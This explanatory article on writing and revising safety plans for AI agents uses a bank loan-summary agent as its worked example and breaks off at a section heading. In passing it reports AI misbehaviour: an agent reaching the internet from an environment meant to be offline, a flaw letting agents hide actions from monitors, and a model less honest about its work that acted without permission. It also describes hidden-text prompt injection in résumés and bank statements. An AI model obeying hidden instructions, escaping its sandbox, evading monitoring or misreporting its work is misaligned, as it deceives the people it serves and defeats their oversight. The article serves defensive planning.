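# Iterative safety planning for AI agents: early drafts, revision and stakeholder review

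## What a safety plan for an AI agent is

A safety plan for an AI agent is a document in which the people responsible for the agent set out its purpose, the ways it could fail, and their chosen measure or response for each failure. Advocates recommend that teams start writing the plan before they build anything, revise it as the agent takes shape, and show it to others before the agent goes into use. Microsoft has urged other organisations to do this since 2025, but the practice is much older and comes from military and aerospace engineering.

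An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that let it take actions over many steps with limited supervision. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a person asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of ordering ingredients locally, and the person notices too late to get a refund.

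### Why agents are hard to plan for

The cheesecake story, though a little silly, contains most of the difficulty. A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone relies on it, but the agent's ticket purchase cost money immediately.

The agent could buy the ticket only because someone had let it spend money with no limit on the amount or the kind of purchase. PrabhKaur and Kaushik (2026), in *Architecting Secure and Trustworthy AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry*, list over-privileged access to tools among the risks of agents. Removing a permission may not be enough to prevent an action. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that may not take some action itself but may send email, so it persuades a person to take the action for it. Owners therefore have to consider everything an agent can cause, directly or indirectly.

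Rare errors accumulate over long tasks because, as Shavit and colleagues point out, an agent may need many correct actions in a row. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a ten-step task without an error about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the formula is too pessimistic, but it explains why success in a short test is weak evidence about a long task. The white paper dates from the GPT-4 era; models have since become much more reliable at each step, and people have given them longer tasks.

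An agent can also change after a team has tested it. In Shavit and colleagues' scheme, the developer sets the model's general abilities, the deployer writes the agent's standing instructions and connects its tools, and the user gives it a goal. Any of them can change the agent's behaviour without consulting the others. For example, the developer may replace the model after the deployer has written a careful safety plan. Microsoft advises teams to record their tests so that they can repeat them as models and agents evolve.

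Because roles are divided this way, several parties could have prevented the trip to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to hand over spending authority, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each of these is a mitigation, a change to the system or its use that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. The sequence of steps from a first cause to the harm is called a failure chain, and someone might intervene at any step. Each party can also blame the other three afterwards, so Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

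Somebody has to write the safety plan, and that person can be the agent's owner. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends giving every agent an ID and an owner, and documenting its intent and scope. The owner doesn't have to be an engineer. According to Microsoft's own data, over 80% of the Fortune 500 run agents that employees made with tools requiring little or no programming. A planning method that only safety specialists can follow would miss many of these agents.

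### Microsoft's advice

The fullest short account of the method is *How to deploy AI safely* by Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, which Microsoft published in May 2025. Zunger previously ran teams at Google responsible for high-capacity search and very large storage systems, according to Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts*. Engineers of such systems assume that parts will break and design around the breakage, and Zunger applies the same assumption to AI. He considers a deployment safe, even if something goes wrong, when the team understands as many of the possible failures as it can, has a plan to keep a failure from growing into a major incident, and is ready to respond to a surprise.

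He reduces the method to four principles. A team should understand what might go wrong and have a plan for each possibility. The plan might be to change the design, to arrange the larger system so that it absorbs the failure of one part, or to make sure the team will notice the failure and have the tools to respond. The last option lets a team go ahead with a risk it cannot remove, provided it has admitted the risk and prepared for it.

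The next principle is to analyse the entire system, including people, for any type of problem. A failure is anything the whole system does that its owners would have to respond to, whether a security breach or an embarrassing front-page story. Zunger makes the scope this broad because of how organisations divide responsibility. He describes a security team that thinks a problem is a privacy matter while the privacy team thinks it is a security matter, so neither deals with it. Elsewhere, Microsoft reports his warning that engineers who concentrate on hardening one piece of software may make it so awkward to use that frustrated users try to get around the controls. Nobody would find that failure by examining the software alone. Zunger expects this principle to be the most important of the four, because the remedy for a fault in one component very often lies in another component or in what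 people do.

Planning for failure should begin when someone first has the idea for the project and continue until the system shuts down. The owners should reconsider how the system might fail whenever it or its situation changes. A review trigger is an event or date that requires them to do this, so a manager can check whether they are keeping the plan current.

The remaining principle is to write all this down, with a short description of the system and the problem it addresses. Zunger warns that without that description, later readers, possibly including the people who wrote the plan, won't understand it.

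Zunger asks reviewers to judge whether the plan covers everything that might go wrong, including how it handles surprises, and whether the proposed solutions make sense. To check coverage, a team can draw up a coverage matrix, a table of failures against mitigations, and look for any failure without a mitigation. The matrix can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to list, so a table that looks complete may give false comfort.

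Zunger says that these principles aren't specific to AI and would also serve for planning a school field trip. For AI, he adds that error is intrinsic to how the technology works. He advises designers to imagine a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires in the AI's place, and to add the checks they would want for those people. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) advises owners to use this comparison before giving an AI system anything consequential to do. They should decide at what point a very new employee would have to stop and check, and what that employee would have to show them.

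The comparison is useful because most managers already know how to supervise a beginner. It also keeps attention on the people and data around the AI. In one of Zunger's examples, a bank's loan tool is designed to use the average length of an applicant's continuous employment over five years but receives the average length of each job. The tool processes the number correctly but badly misjudges consultants, who string short jobs together. A human clerk would have made the same mistake. The comparison fits poorly on scale, because a new hire makes mistakes at the pace of one person, while the effects of an agent's mistakes can multiply rapidly, as Microsoft acknowledges. A check that catches a beginner's error by the end of the day may come far too late for an agent.

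In *The importance of a written AI safety plan*, an article on its Inside Track site, Microsoft advises teams to draft the plan early, when a list or an outline is enough, and to update it as the solution matures. Teams should then take it to stakeholders and leaders for feedback and buy-in. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, approves, uses or is affected by the agent. Microsoft expects that colleagues may point out risks the team missed, and that everyone will come to agree on what to do when something goes wrong. It also advises leaders to make a template for the plan and build it into ordinary work. According to Microsoft's *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure*, the company did something similar with its own AI rules, adding them to security procedures and an impact assessment template that employees already knew.

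In the same article, Zunger claims that where people write safety plans for everything, the rate of errors "goes down dramatically". He gives no figures to support this. His claim deserves some weight because he is an experienced practitioner, but he works for a company that sells tools for building agents, and he does not describe a comparison with teams that wrote no plan.

Zunger and colleagues have expanded the method into a book, InformIT's *Building Safer Technology* (2027). Its table of contents lists a six-page template for a "resiliency plan", their name for much the same document, along with checklists for brainstorming failures and a completed sample plan for AI-assisted bank loans.

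### Documents that people confuse with a safety plan

Several other documents have similar names or overlapping contents.

| Document | Scope | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | One agent and the work around it | Deciding what to do about each failure, from the first idea until shutdown |
| Safety case | One system in one stated use | Persuading a reviewer that the system is safe enough |
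| Company-wide safety framework | All the models or products of a company | Setting the tests and approvals that each one needs |
| Incident response plan | Incidents, often across many systems | Organising people once something has gone wrong |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A team writing a safety case has a burden of proof that a team writing a safety plan does not. In a plan, the team can write that it has found no good mitigation for some failure and is still looking, which is useful because colleagues can see what work remains. The same gap in a safety case may make the argument fail. Much of a good plan can later be used in a safety case, and some engineers keep both documents up to date while the system runs.

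Laboratories and large software companies write frameworks at a higher level. Microsoft described its framework to the British government in October 2023, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, summarizes it in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). The framework included red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a joint board with OpenAI to review the most advanced models before release. Such a board can review a model carefully without knowing that a bakery will later connect it to a company credit card, so the bakery needs its own plan.

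The incident response plan is the document most similar to a safety plan, since both contain responses. Agent owners write the responses in a safety plan as response rules, which are agreed statements of what people will do, who will do it and how fast if a given failure occurs. An incident response plan starts instead with the team, contacts and authority that an organisation needs in any emergency, including one that nobody foresaw. InformIT's contents list for *Building Safer Technology* also separates the two subjects, with a chapter on managing incidents and a separate template for the safety plan. Those responsible can rehearse either plan in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an invented incident.

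The phrase "AI safety plan" also has an unrelated meaning. BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* is about plans for society as a whole to avoid catastrophe from AI, which should cover misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control. An agent's owner could not write such a plan and does not need one to deploy a purchasing assistant.

### The origin in system safety engineering

Zunger presents his principles as a return to basics and relates them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. An older precursor is system safety, which the publisher of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* traces to aerospace engineers of the 1950s. The US Department of Defense made it a standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Under the current edition, contractors compile a preliminary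 list of hazards before a detailed design exists. They then track each hazard, its mitigations and its remaining risk through the life of the system. An official with the right authority must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

Microsoft's advice has recognisable versions of the early list, the record that people keep current and the named person who accepts the remaining risk. But a weapons programme runs for years and has safety engineers and contracts that require the paperwork, while an office worker can assemble an agent in an afternoon. Safety engineers also disagree about how well the tradition's techniques have aged. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, argues that the basic methods date from a simpler, analogue world and that software-intensive systems that include people need an approach built on systems thinking. Her argument supports Zunger's insistence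 on analysing the whole system, but it also gives reason not to assume that a method that worked for aircraft will work for agents.

### The claims behind the advice

The case for these plans depends on three claims, and the long history of the practice does not settle any of them. The first is that drafting early helps. A team can change a design easily before it has built anything, but it also knows the least then about how the agent will behave, and its first list of failures may focus its attention on the wrong ones.

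Another claim is that safety plans must be revised. Agents change, as described above, and even an unchanged agent can surprise its owners. Microsoft warns developers that some agents look fine in testing and then behave very differently with real users, data and systems. This is why there is interest in limited release, which means use by few people, with few permissions and under close monitoring, before access widens. Whether owners will rewrite a plan they regard as finished depends more on the organisation than on the AI.

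The last claim is that review by other people both finds missed risks and builds agreement. Planners in other fields act on a similar belief. *Develop the Plan*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, tells planners to write a draft, ask for comments, decide which to adopt, and take the result to senior leaders for approval. Microsoft's short list lacks the step of deciding which comments to adopt. That step matters because the two benefits of review can conflict. A reviewer finds a missed risk by disagreeing with the draft, and a group that wants quick agreement may leave the objection out.

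## Writing the first draft before the agent is built

A first draft may be only a list, but it should describe the solution clearly enough that the team could explain it to an end user, as Microsoft suggests. A finished plan is longer. The sample plan for AI-assisted bank loans in *Building Safer Technology* takes up about eight pages, judging by InformIT's contents list.

Zunger's loan tool is meant to help a bank's loan officers. The steps below take it from an idea to version 1 of a plan. The misread employment figure, the types of analysis error and the extra scrutiny of large loans come from Zunger. The other details of the bank are illustrative.

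### Stating the problem and describing the process

Teams often mistake a solution for the problem. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) gives the example of a team that wants to add real-time collaboration to a document editor. Clarity, a free tool that takes engineers through questions about a project before they write code, would prompt the team to consider whether users must see one another's cursors or only need to be sure that nobody loses their work. The team would build a different system in each case, with different ways of failing.

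"We need to automate lending" describes a solution to the bank's problem, which is that officers spend two hours reading documents for every application. The bank can solve that problem with an agent that reads and summarizes the documents while an officer still decides, so it doesn't have to plan for an agent that lends money on its own.

At this point the team should also ask whether it needs AI. Zunger says AI is probably the wrong tool if a system must give the right answer every time. The agent can summarize a bank statement, but ordinary software should calculate the monthly repayment.

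Next, the team writes down everything that happens between the application and its final outcome, including what people do. This applies even to a bank that buys its AI software, because, as Zunger points out, the buyer still builds the business process around the software.

The applicant first supplies a form, some bank statements and permission to fetch a credit record, and software turns part of this into figures such as length of employment. The AI model is used only in the next step, when the agent analyses the material against the bank's lending criteria and writes a one-page summary with a recommendation. A loan officer sees the summary on a screen, makes the decision and sends a letter. The bank later changes a decision if an applicant shows that it was wrong, and changes its criteria when it learns which borrowers repaid.

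### Listing the failures

A team can look for failures by starting from the system, from an attacker, or from a person who could be harmed. It should try all three, because each tends to reveal failures that the others miss.

Starting from the system means going through the process and asking how each step could go wrong. Zunger lists five errors that people and AI both make when they analyse something:

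- The input is wrong.
- The input is right but means something other than the analysis assumes, as with the employment figure.
- The analysis contains information that the input does not support, which AI developers call hallucination.
- The analysis leaves out something that changes the picture, such as the parental leave behind a gap in someone's income.
- The analysis gives weight to factors that nobody meant it to prioritise.

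He also warns that people are likely to misinterpret information passed from one team to another or from a machine to a person. For example, a loan officer might read "recommend refusal" as a firm verdict even though the agent was missing two bank statements.

An attacker at the bank is anyone who tries to get a loan, or someone's data, dishonestly. Microsoft describes job applicants who put white text on the white background of a résumé, telling any AI that reads it to call them an excellent fit. The AI may follow these instructions even though a person reading the résumé wouldn't see them. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and a loan applicant could do the same in a bank statement. Microsoft lists deliberate misuse as a separate group of risks. For example, an officer who wanted to approve a friend's loan could run the agent repeatedly with different notes until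 it recommended approval.

To start from the people who could be harmed, the team lists everyone with something to lose and works backwards from the worst outcome for each. The list includes the applicant, the loan officer who takes the blame, and the applicant's former wife, whose payments appear in his bank statements. This approach can reveal harms that occur even when the agent works as specified. If the bank's criteria favour people who stay in one job, an agent could apply them correctly and still turn away consultants who would have repaid. An engineer checking the agent against its specification would find nothing wrong. Leveson's method of hazard analysis also begins with the losses that people want to prevent.

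The team should keep unlikely failures on the list for now, since a measure it adopts for another reason may also deal with them without extra work. Microsoft advises brainstorming as broadly as possible and then grouping the failures that a team can address in the same way. For example, a wrong employment figure and a debt that the agent made up have different causes, but the same check might catch both because each puts a false statement in front of the loan officer.

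Clarity partly automates this work. Several AI "thinkers" separately examine the proposed system for security problems, human error, hostile use and operational trouble. The team then groups the results and traces how each failure would unfold. Microsoft claims that this catches far more than a single reviewer typically would, but it reports no comparison. Experiments on how people list failures in groups give some support for making separate lists first.

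### Tracing a failure chain

Suppose an applicant has worked without a break for five years on ten contracts of equal length. Because of the misread figure, he appears to have six months of employment instead of five years. The agent treats the figure as correct and writes that his employment is unstable, without mentioning the contracts in its summary. The loan officer has forty files to get through and accepts the recommendation. The applicant gets a letter citing insufficient employment history and borrows from another bank. The first bank records no loss, so nobody there learns of the mistake.

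To break this chain, an engineer could define the figure properly, or the screen could show the dates of each job beside it. A second officer could read the original documents. The letter could invite the applicant, who is most likely to notice the mistake, to correct the facts.

The better definition stops this failure completely but does nothing about most others. The second officer might catch a misread figure, an invented debt or a missing fact, but only in the files they read. A plan usually needs both kinds of mitigation, because a change close to the cause generally gives strong protection against one failure, while a check close to the harm gives weaker protection against many.

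To find the most useful checks, the team traces several chains and looks for shared steps. In the chain for the hidden instruction, the applicant plants the text, the agent recommends approval, the officer agrees and the bank pays out. The consultant's chain also includes the officer's decision, so an independent check there helps with both. The invitation to correct the facts helps only the consultant, since an applicant who got a loan by deception won't report the error.

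### Filling in the coverage matrix

The team can now check which mitigations address which failures. In the matrix below, "yes" means a mitigation would probably stop or reveal the failure in the cases it covers. The second reviewer works from the original documents and does not see the agent's recommendation.

| Failure | Written definition of every figure | Links from summary to documents | Second review of a random sample | Applicant can correct the facts |
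|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment figure has the wrong meaning | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Document contains a hidden instruction | No | No | Partly | No |
| Summary includes an invented fact | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Summary omits an important fact | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Agent weighs factors that the bank did not intend | No | No | Partly | No |
| Officer misreads the summary or barely reads it | No | No | Partly | Partly |
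| Bank gets no repayment record for people it refused | No | No | No | No |

The bottom row is empty because the bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Its records therefore contain no evidence about the good applicants it turned away. If it uses those records to revise its criteria, it may repeat its mistakes with growing confidence. A second reviewer can disagree with a refusal but can't show that the applicant would have repaid.

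The matrix also shows how much the bank would rely on the second review, the only measure with an entry in six of the seven rows. The review would give less protection than those entries suggest, because it covers only a sample of decisions. If the bank reviews a fraction *s* of its decisions at random, and a fault affects *k* applicants, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. With a 5% sample, that is about 64% for a fault affecting 20 people and about 95% for one affecting 60. The bank would probably discover a repeated fault, though perhaps not until it had harmed dozens of people, and would usually miss a fault that happened only once.

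Counting the mitigations in a row can therefore mislead. Two mitigations that both rely on a careful loan officer will fail together on a busy afternoon, so the team should treat them as little better than one. The team should look for rows whose mitigations all share a weakness, as well as empty rows.

### Version 1 of the loan plan

The team then adds measures to address the gaps. For hidden instructions, Microsoft recommends tools that help an AI system separate its instructions from the data it is processing, along with thorough tests using malicious input. The bank can also withhold the power to approve loans from the agent, so that a successful attack produces only a bad recommendation.

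When criteria are unclear, Zunger recommends writing test cases and having several people judge each one independently. If the judges disagree, the team rewrites the criteria until their judgments match each other and what the team intended. The bank can do this before it builds anything by giving a few loan officers invented applications. If the officers read the same rule differently, the rule has a fault that would otherwise be carried over to the agent.

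The draft first states the problem ("officers spend two hours reading documents for every application"), then the solution ("an agent summarizes the documents and recommends a decision, which an officer makes"), and then the failures.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What the bank will do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The employment figure gives the length of each job, so consultants look unreliable | Define every figure in writing and test the definitions on invented applicants, including consultants |
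| Data | An applicant hides an instruction in a document | Screen documents for instructions, test with hostile documents, and give the agent no power to approve loans |
| Analysis | The agent invents a fact, omits one, or weighs factors that the bank did not intend | Link each statement to its source, have a second officer review a random sample, and compare recommendations across many applicants |
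| Presentation | The officer takes a tentative recommendation for a firm one | Show missing documents above the recommendation and try out the screen with officers |
| Decision | The officer accepts recommendations without reading the summary | Send large loans, and cases where reviewers disagree, to a senior officer |
| Revision | The bank never learns about good applicants whom it refused | Let applicants correct the facts. No adequate measure yet for the criteria; the lending manager will propose one before launch |
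| Any | Something that is not on this list | The lending manager can switch the agent off, and officers will read the documents themselves |

The last row covers surprises. It commits the bank to being able to notice a problem, stop the agent and carry on without it. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide to governing AI agents, lists channels for users to report problems, simple logging and incident response procedures among the basic practices for organisations at an early stage. The bank can go back to manual work only while it still has enough officers who know how to read a loan file. If it sacks half of them after a successful launch, it removes a mitigation, perhaps without anyone consulting the plan.

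Writing the first draft has already changed the design. The bank has decided not to let the agent approve loans, and it has learned before launch that it has no good way to revise its criteria.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

The first draft should concentrate on the few choices that become much harder to change once people depend on the agent or it has begun to act. The layout of a screen can wait, because the bank can change it in an afternoon.

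One such choice is what the agent may do. Microsoft advises giving an agent its own identity, access only to what it needs, and no capabilities beyond its job, a principle it calls "least agency". It also says that ordinary software, never the AI, should decide who has access to what. The bank can easily add a permission later, but removing one will be harder. If the agent has been emailing applicants, for example, officers will have organised their work around that. It is safer to start with too few permissions and add more when officers ask for them.

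The team must also work out which of the agent's actions people can undo. An officer can throw away a refusal letter the agent has drafted, but can't recall one it has posted. The bank could hold outgoing letters for a day, or have the agent mark files for deletion without deleting them. Adding these safeguards after an accident will help later applicants but won't recover files the agent has already deleted.

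The team should also decide early what to log, because it can't later recover data it didn't record. Suppose the bank discovers in March that the employment figure has been wrong since November. It can find the applicants it wrongly refused and write to them only if it logged the figure in each summary as well as the final decision. The logs should cover actions as well as text. Microsoft says that judging an agent's safety means looking at which tools it used and what side effects followed. Zunger adds that careful logs let a team monitor which factors influence decisions in practice and compare them with the factors it intended. Detailed logs of loan applications contain private financial data, so the plan should also state who may read them and when the bank will delete them.

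Finally, the team decides where a person must approve something. Zunger wants more experienced people to check at well-chosen moments, not at every stage. The bank's choice affects its staffing and what it can promise customers. If the bank advertises a decision within five minutes, no officer will have time to read the documents, and the bank can't add a proper check later without breaking that promise.

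### Testing the claim that late fixes cost more

Advocates of early planning often say that it saves money. Microsoft claims, without giving data, that the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, such as a decision to give an agent access to some tool. By the time testers find the problem, the team has largely built the system. Microsoft's claim relies partly on hindsight, since an investigator can trace nearly any failure back to a design decision.

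Software engineers have made a similar argument since 1976, when Barry Boehm reported that errors become more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. A mistake in one sentence of the requirements, the description of what the software must do, can lead programmers to write hundreds of lines of wrong code, which other people then test and document. Many later writers copied a chart from Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. It used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. The cost rose less steeply for small projects.

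In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind this rule. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, mostly old ones, and nobody could check the original data any longer. One much later table cited nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Still, in a small survey, working programmers agreed with a version of the rule more strongly than with any of the ten other maxims listed.

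The researchers then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. Many teams were building banking systems, websites or medical devices. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work and record each defect, including the phases in which it was introduced and removed. For defects introduced in the same phase, the researchers compared how long it took to remove them early and late. They disregarded differences that were statistically insignificant or trivially small.

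The researchers found that catching a defect later had almost no effect on how long it took to fix. The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix when developers caught it in a requirements review, 10 minutes when they caught it testing individual pieces of code, and 24 minutes when they caught it testing the whole system. Fix times varied so widely that the differences between these medians were not statistically significant. For design defects, the median rose from 11 minutes in the first review to 13 in the system test. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in tests of individual pieces of code. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, the researchers found nothing close to Boehm's hundredfold rise.

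The study is the largest on the subject that its authors know of, and it is enough to refute the idea that late fixes always cost vastly more. It has limits that matter here, most of which Menzies and colleagues discuss themselves:

- They had no data on what happened after delivery, when customers were using the software.
- They did not separate serious defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.
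- They divided the time for each task by the number of defects that the task uncovered. One very expensive defect found alongside several trivial ones would therefore look cheap.
- The teams were probably more careful than most. They removed 44% of their defects before they began coding. Two of the researchers also worked for the institute that developed and promotes the Team Software Process, as the paper discloses.

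The researchers suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and working methods may have reduced it. An aircraft carrier may be an exception, they say, because a bad early decision about its basic architecture may be too expensive to change, even though engineers can keep changing the smaller programs that run on board.

### Why safety decisions differ from ordinary defects

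A manager shouldn't justify a safety plan by promising that each hour of planning will save a hundred hours of repairs. The best available data suggest that a team on a modest project could just as well fix an ordinary defect later. AI coding tools may strengthen this point. Microsoft argues that because software has become easy to write, the harder question is why to build it. But a team that can write code quickly can presumably rewrite it quickly too, so it loses less by building the wrong thing first.

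The better argument for starting early is that it can prevent harm. Menzies and colleagues measured the minutes developers spent on a fix, which doesn't account for the harm an error causes before it is fixed. If the bank corrects its employment figure after six months, the fix may take a developer only 15 minutes, but consultants will have lost houses they wanted to buy, and the bank will have to find them, apologise and perhaps pay compensation.

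A rough calculation shows when early analysis is worthwhile. Let *A* be the effort of analysing a choice now, and *p* the probability that the team would otherwise choose badly and that the analysis would prevent it. Let *E* be the effort of correcting the choice now, and *L* the effort of correcting it after launch plus any harm to other people. Early analysis is worthwhile if *p*(*L* − *E*) is greater than *A*. In the study, *L* and *E* were nearly equal for most defects, so there was little to gain. But suppose the analysis takes two days and *L* exceeds *E* by the equivalent of 200 days. The analysis is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1%. A team won't know these numbers accurately, but it can usually tell whether *L* is close to *E* or much larger.

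An agent's permissions, logs, approvals and irreversible actions resemble the basic architecture that Menzies and colleagues set apart from the rest of the software. In one project they reviewed, a missile defence system with a million lines of code, engineers found that the cost of fixes rose only slowly. Boehm credited this to their having removed the architectural risks early. This is only one expert's explanation of one project, but it suggests that it makes sense to settle the few hard-to-reverse choices before building and leave wording, layout and thresholds to testing.

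### Planning with little knowledge

The team's lack of knowledge at the start remains an objection to early drafting. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

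The bank faces this problem on a small scale. In the first week nobody knows whether loan officers will read the agent's summaries or just click "accept". A year later the bank will know, but by then it may have cut its staff and promised its customers quick decisions.

Collingridge's own answer was to stop relying on prediction and to prefer choices that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For an agent, that means the choices described above: few permissions, actions that someone can undo, good logs and a way of working without the agent. Each of these can help even when the team didn't foresee the failure. However, keeping officers in practice at reading loan files is expensive, and managers will be tempted to save the money if nothing has gone wrong for a year.

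The dilemma is also less severe for an agent than for a car, because a team can build a rough version in days and learn from its mistakes before anyone depends on it. Zunger describes AI development as a cycle of prototyping, breaking and fixing, and expects testing to take far more of a team's time than it does with traditional software. Even before writing any code, the bank knows what data the agent will read and who will suffer if it wrongly refuses someone.

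### The pull of the first list

An early list could also narrow the team's attention through anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to their starting point.

A 1978 experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gives some support to this. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. Some participants saw a version without several major causes, such as ignition faults. These participants should have assigned the missing share to "all other problems", but they raised their estimate for that category far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. The participants were judging someone else's list about a familiar machine, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to a team reviewing its own draft, but it suggests that people reading a tidy table will underestimate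 what is missing from it.

Advocates of early drafting can reply that a team with no written list doesn't have an open mind either. Its members already have some failures in mind, and these will influence the design just as much, but nobody else can see or criticise them. This reply is good but incomplete, because a written table has more authority than a vague worry.

The team can reduce the danger with a few easy habits. Several people can list failures separately before anyone sees the draft. Someone who joins the project later can write a fresh list before reading the old one. Listing failures again from the point of view of an attacker or a refused applicant also helps, because it makes people start somewhere new. Neither Microsoft nor Zunger reports a trial comparing teams that drafted early with teams that waited, so the size of the danger and the effect of these habits are matters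 of judgement.

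## Deciding when the plan must be revised

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet during training, from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's safety case for the model's training had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company statement quoted in the India.com report *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. A gap in the network controls had made that assumption false.

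Every safety plan depends on assumptions, and teams often leave them unwritten. In version 1 of the loan plan, for example, the bank tolerates some risk from instructions hidden in applicants' documents because the agent can't approve a loan. If someone later gives the agent that power, the plan's entry for that risk becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it.

### Why a plan expires

Safety engineers in aviation or nuclear power can often leave a finished safety argument unchanged for years. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that systems in these fields have fixed specifications and give the same output for the same input, so the argument mostly holds until the next design change or certification. AI developers, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and the model's behaviour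 varies with the wording of its instructions.

Lee and colleagues also point out that teams often judge an AI system by comparing it with people or older software that nobody certified. The bank might claim that its agent overlooks no more facts than loan officers did when they worked alone. That claim fails if the officers improve, or if the bank measured them in an unusually busy month.

An entry in the plan can stop being true when the model, its instructions, tools, permissions, users or surroundings change. Changes to the first four usually leave a record, but users and surroundings tend to change without one. For example, the officers may read summaries less carefully after months of finding them sound, or a trick for fooling loan software may spread among fraudsters.

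A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. If a bank's plan relied on the agent asking permission, such an upgrade would have weakened the plan.

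Changing an agent's model can remove much of the evidence for its safety. Suppose the bank gives its agent *n* documents containing hidden instructions, and the agent resists all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the bank can be fairly confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of documents like these. When the vendor replaces the model, those results still support a guess about the new one, but the bank can't claim a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence until it repeats the tests.

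Testing each change separately is also not enough. A bank that tries the new model with the old instructions, and the new instructions with the old model, hasn't tested the new model with the new instructions, which is the combination it is about to use.

### A revision procedure

The team first writes beside each entry what must remain true for that entry to work. "The agent is reliable" is too vague, because nobody could tell when it stopped being true. "An officer sees every application" is better. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly commits to documenting its justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

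Each assumption then needs an indicator, something the team can observe that would show the assumption failing. Some of the bank's might look like this:

| Measure in the loan plan | Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Screen documents for hidden instructions | The screening tool recognises the tricks that applicants use | Share of hostile test documents that get through, with new tricks added every month |
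| A second officer reviews a random sample | Reviewers have time to read the original documents | Share of deliberate errors in test files that reviewers find |
| Applicants can correct the facts | People read the refusal letter and understand it | Corrections per hundred refusals |
| An officer makes each decision | Officers read the summary before they decide | Time spent on each file, and how often officers overrule the agent |
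| The lending manager can switch the agent off | Enough officers can still do the work by hand | Files completed on a trial day without the agent, once a quarter |

An indicator can look healthy after its assumption has failed. If corrections from applicants fall to zero, the bank may have stopped making mistakes, or its letters may no longer explain how to complain. Automatic monitoring has the same weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Deliberate errors are useful because the bank knows how many there are and can tell when they go unreported.

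When something changes, the team goes down the column of assumptions and marks every entry that depends on it. If the vendor replaces the model, the bank marks its tests for hidden instructions and for invented facts. The written definition of length of employment doesn't depend on the model, so the bank can leave it unmarked. Indirect dependencies are easier to miss. Officers might trust a weak recommendation because the new model writes more fluently, so the team should ask the people who do each step whether the change affects them.

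The team then retests the marked entries. It should repeat the old tests exactly, so that the results can be compared, and add a few tests for anything new. It should also choose the pass mark before anyone sees the results, since people find reasons to accept a score once they have a launch date.

Finally, someone records what changed, which entries the team considered, the test results, the decision and who made it. The record should include decisions to change nothing, because otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the team reviewed an entry and kept it or never reviewed it.

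OpenAI took much the same steps after the September incident. It stopped the affected run, paused other tool-using work with its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI says it fixed them before training resumed on 1 October. It also barred internet access from the training environment and decided never to resume training the model involved. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate weaknesses they reported, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of those fixes.

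### Choosing review triggers

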